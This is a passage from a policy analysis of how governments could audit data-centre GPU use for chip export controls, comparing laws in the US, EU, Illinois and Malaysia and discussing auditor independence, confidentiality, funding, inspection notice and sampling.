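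Their purpose, however, is to find breaches of cybersecurity requirements. An authority could plausibly ask how a GPU verifies its firmware updates. It would find it harder to justify demanding the power sensor's averaging period, since poor averaging isn't a security flaw. The documentation duty also doesn't cover most products sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them, so it excludes the H100s now in European data centres. And the authority has to protect trade secrets, so auditors who rely on a counter might never learn what the authority found out about it.

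### Illinois and Malaysia

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits of AI developers. Six consecutive 60-day training runs could start and finish between two audits, and the auditor would depend on the records the developer had kept. Job records and Fleet Intelligence readings can both expire, so those from the start of the period could be gone before the auditor arrived. An annual audit of compute use would need a rule requiring developers to keep these records, preferably with daily hashes of the logs.

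Malaysia plans to require disclosure of GPU imports and power use. Together, these figures allow a rough check on whether a data centre has reported all its chips, though they contain no information about its customers. Suppose a data centre reports importing 5,000 H100s. In Nvidia's own eight-GPU servers, which draw up to 10.2 kilowatts each, these would need at most 6.4 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads might bring the total to 8.3 megawatts. If the site regularly draws 12 megawatts, the unexplained 3.7 megawatts would be enough for about 2,200 more H100s. That power could be going to ordinary web servers, but an inspector would have reason to ask what is using it.

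Import figures don't show whether chips stayed at the site that received them. If a site received 5,000 chips and sent 2,000 on to China, the figures would still show 5,000, so Malaysia would also have to record exports and sales within the country. Low power use might then reveal the missing chips, unless the operator claimed they were idle.

### How little reaches the vendor's documentation

| Law or proposal | Who has to open something | What | To whom |
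|---|---|---|---|
| US remote access rule | Data centres and chip sellers | Customer checks and some sales figures | Sellers, then BIS |
| Chip Security Act (pending) | Chipmakers, and perhaps buyers | Chip locations or inventories, suspected diversion | Commerce Department |
| AI Act | Model developers | Compute and energy figures, the model and its code | European Commission and its experts |
| Cyber Resilience Act (main duties from December 2027) | Makers of digital products | Design and security documentation | National authorities |
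| Illinois SB 315 | AI developers | Annual audit | Auditors |
| Malaysia's plan | Data-centre industry | GPU imports and power use | Malaysian government |

Most of these duties fall on operators and developers. Chipmakers have to answer questions about sales, locations and, in Europe, security. None of the six would require Nvidia to publish what its activity counters measure or the order in which cuBLAS adds numbers. The US rule even takes its basic unit, a chip's processing performance, from the manufacturer's own claims.

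A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China is a partial exception. Its licence conditions (Federal Register, 2026) require an independent third party to test the chips, much as academics did when they measured Blackwell's arithmetic without Nvidia's help. The conditions also limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50 per cent of what US customers receive, so officials have to see the vendor's sales totals.

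BIS could attach more demanding conditions to future licences, such as requiring a written definition of each counter that a data centre's audit depends on. Nvidia would find these definitions far easier to provide than firmware source code. A government that controls access to a market can get some documentation without a special law, as Britain did with Huawei.

### Who does the auditing

**Independence.** Nvidia sells the chips, writes the tool that tracks them and, under the US rule, may collect the customer checks of the data centres that buy from it. Its count of Megaspeed's GPUs may well have been accurate, but a regulator could not describe it as independent. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, in November 2026. He maintains that Nvidia obeyed the law.

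An auditor can still use Nvidia's tool if the auditor checks the signed reports itself. The auditor's contract should also let it finish the audit if Nvidia closes its account partway through.

**Confidentiality.** The US rule requires data centres to show their customer checks to a supplier. Nvidia holds shares in some neoclouds, including CoreWeave, and a rival neocloud may not want Nvidia to see its customers' names. A neutral firm could hold the checks and tell the supplier only whether the restricted customers together exceeded the threshold. The supplier would still need enough detail to satisfy BIS, and BIS would have to accept the arrangement. Training data and model weights can stay in the building while the auditor takes away only a verdict, as in the replay schemes.

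An audit needs several kinds of expertise. Tracing a Singapore company to its ultimate parent takes someone who has investigated money laundering, reconciling 35 million chip-hours takes a data engineer, and spotting a replica server takes someone who has installed real ones. Few people can do all three, and governments have been short of them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in 2023 that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

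Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes the good point that the "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act needn't be surprise audits. An operator that knows the date could take servers away before a visit or bring them back for one. The 95 servers that hold enough H100s to exceed the US threshold weigh about 12 tonnes, so one large lorry could carry them.

Nuclear inspectors give much less warning. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's model Additional Protocol, they normally give 24 hours' notice, and as little as two hours for another part of a site they are already visiting. By contrast, a BIS policy of October 2022 gives a foreign government 60 days to permit a requested check, which is long enough to empty most buildings. If the government has not permitted the check by then, BIS moves to put the company on its Unverified List, and after another 60 days it moves towards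 adding the company to the much harsher Entity List.

Short notice doesn't stop an operator from showing the same servers at two sites on different days. Inspectors could visit both sites at the same time or record each chip's attestation key, which would appear twice if the operator had moved the chip.

**Payment.** Whoever pays for an audit can apply pressure, but the terms of the arrangement matter more than who pays. Huawei paid for the Banbury centre and still received damaging reports, whereas under S.A.F.E. the vendor both pays the reviewer and chooses it. For chips, a small levy might work better. At $30,000 per GPU, a 0.5% levy would raise $1.5 million from a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, which should fund a small inspection team for a year. A regulator could then assign the auditors, so that neither Nvidia nor the operator could replace them with friendlier ones.

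### Whether records and site visits suffice for export control

US chip controls depend mainly on which chips exist, where they are and who has access to them. An auditor can check all of these without the vendor's source code. The threshold is based on capacity, so nobody has to estimate utilisation. Avellar and Grunewald rated on-site inspection "high" for checking location.

Inspecting by sample is also manageable. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs has 1,250 eight-GPU servers. If 5 per cent of the servers are dummies, testing 59 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. At ten minutes per server, this takes one team about ten hours. Inspections need no new circuits in the chip, which should please Nvidia and Chinese customers who fear backdoors.

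The opposing argument is that a daily signed report from every chip would leave much shorter gaps between checks than an annual visit. In one alleged smuggling scheme described in the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, the defendants staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. An inspector who runs a test program would catch that, but only on the day of the visit. Chips still leaked despite Nvidia's customer checks and site visits, as Huang conceded in closed-door testimony on 1 December 2026, according to a congressman's account in The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

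Remote access is harder to check through records and site visits because no hardware has to leave the building. An inspector can find every server in place while a tenant resells its access to a company in Shenzhen. Checking whether the exemption for recommender systems applies, or whom a tenant is training models for, requires knowing what the chips run. Paperwork is good evidence of that only if the people who wrote it are honest.

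Records and surprise visits therefore look sufficient to detect most physical smuggling, provided that governments hire enough inspectors. Detecting illicit remote access also requires allocation logs, payment records and, in suspicious cases, a sample of the tenant's jobs to re-run. BIS could require operators to keep and produce this evidence as a condition of each data-centre licence. It has less leverage over a data centre that never applies for a licence because it has told its supplier that all its tenants are Singaporean.
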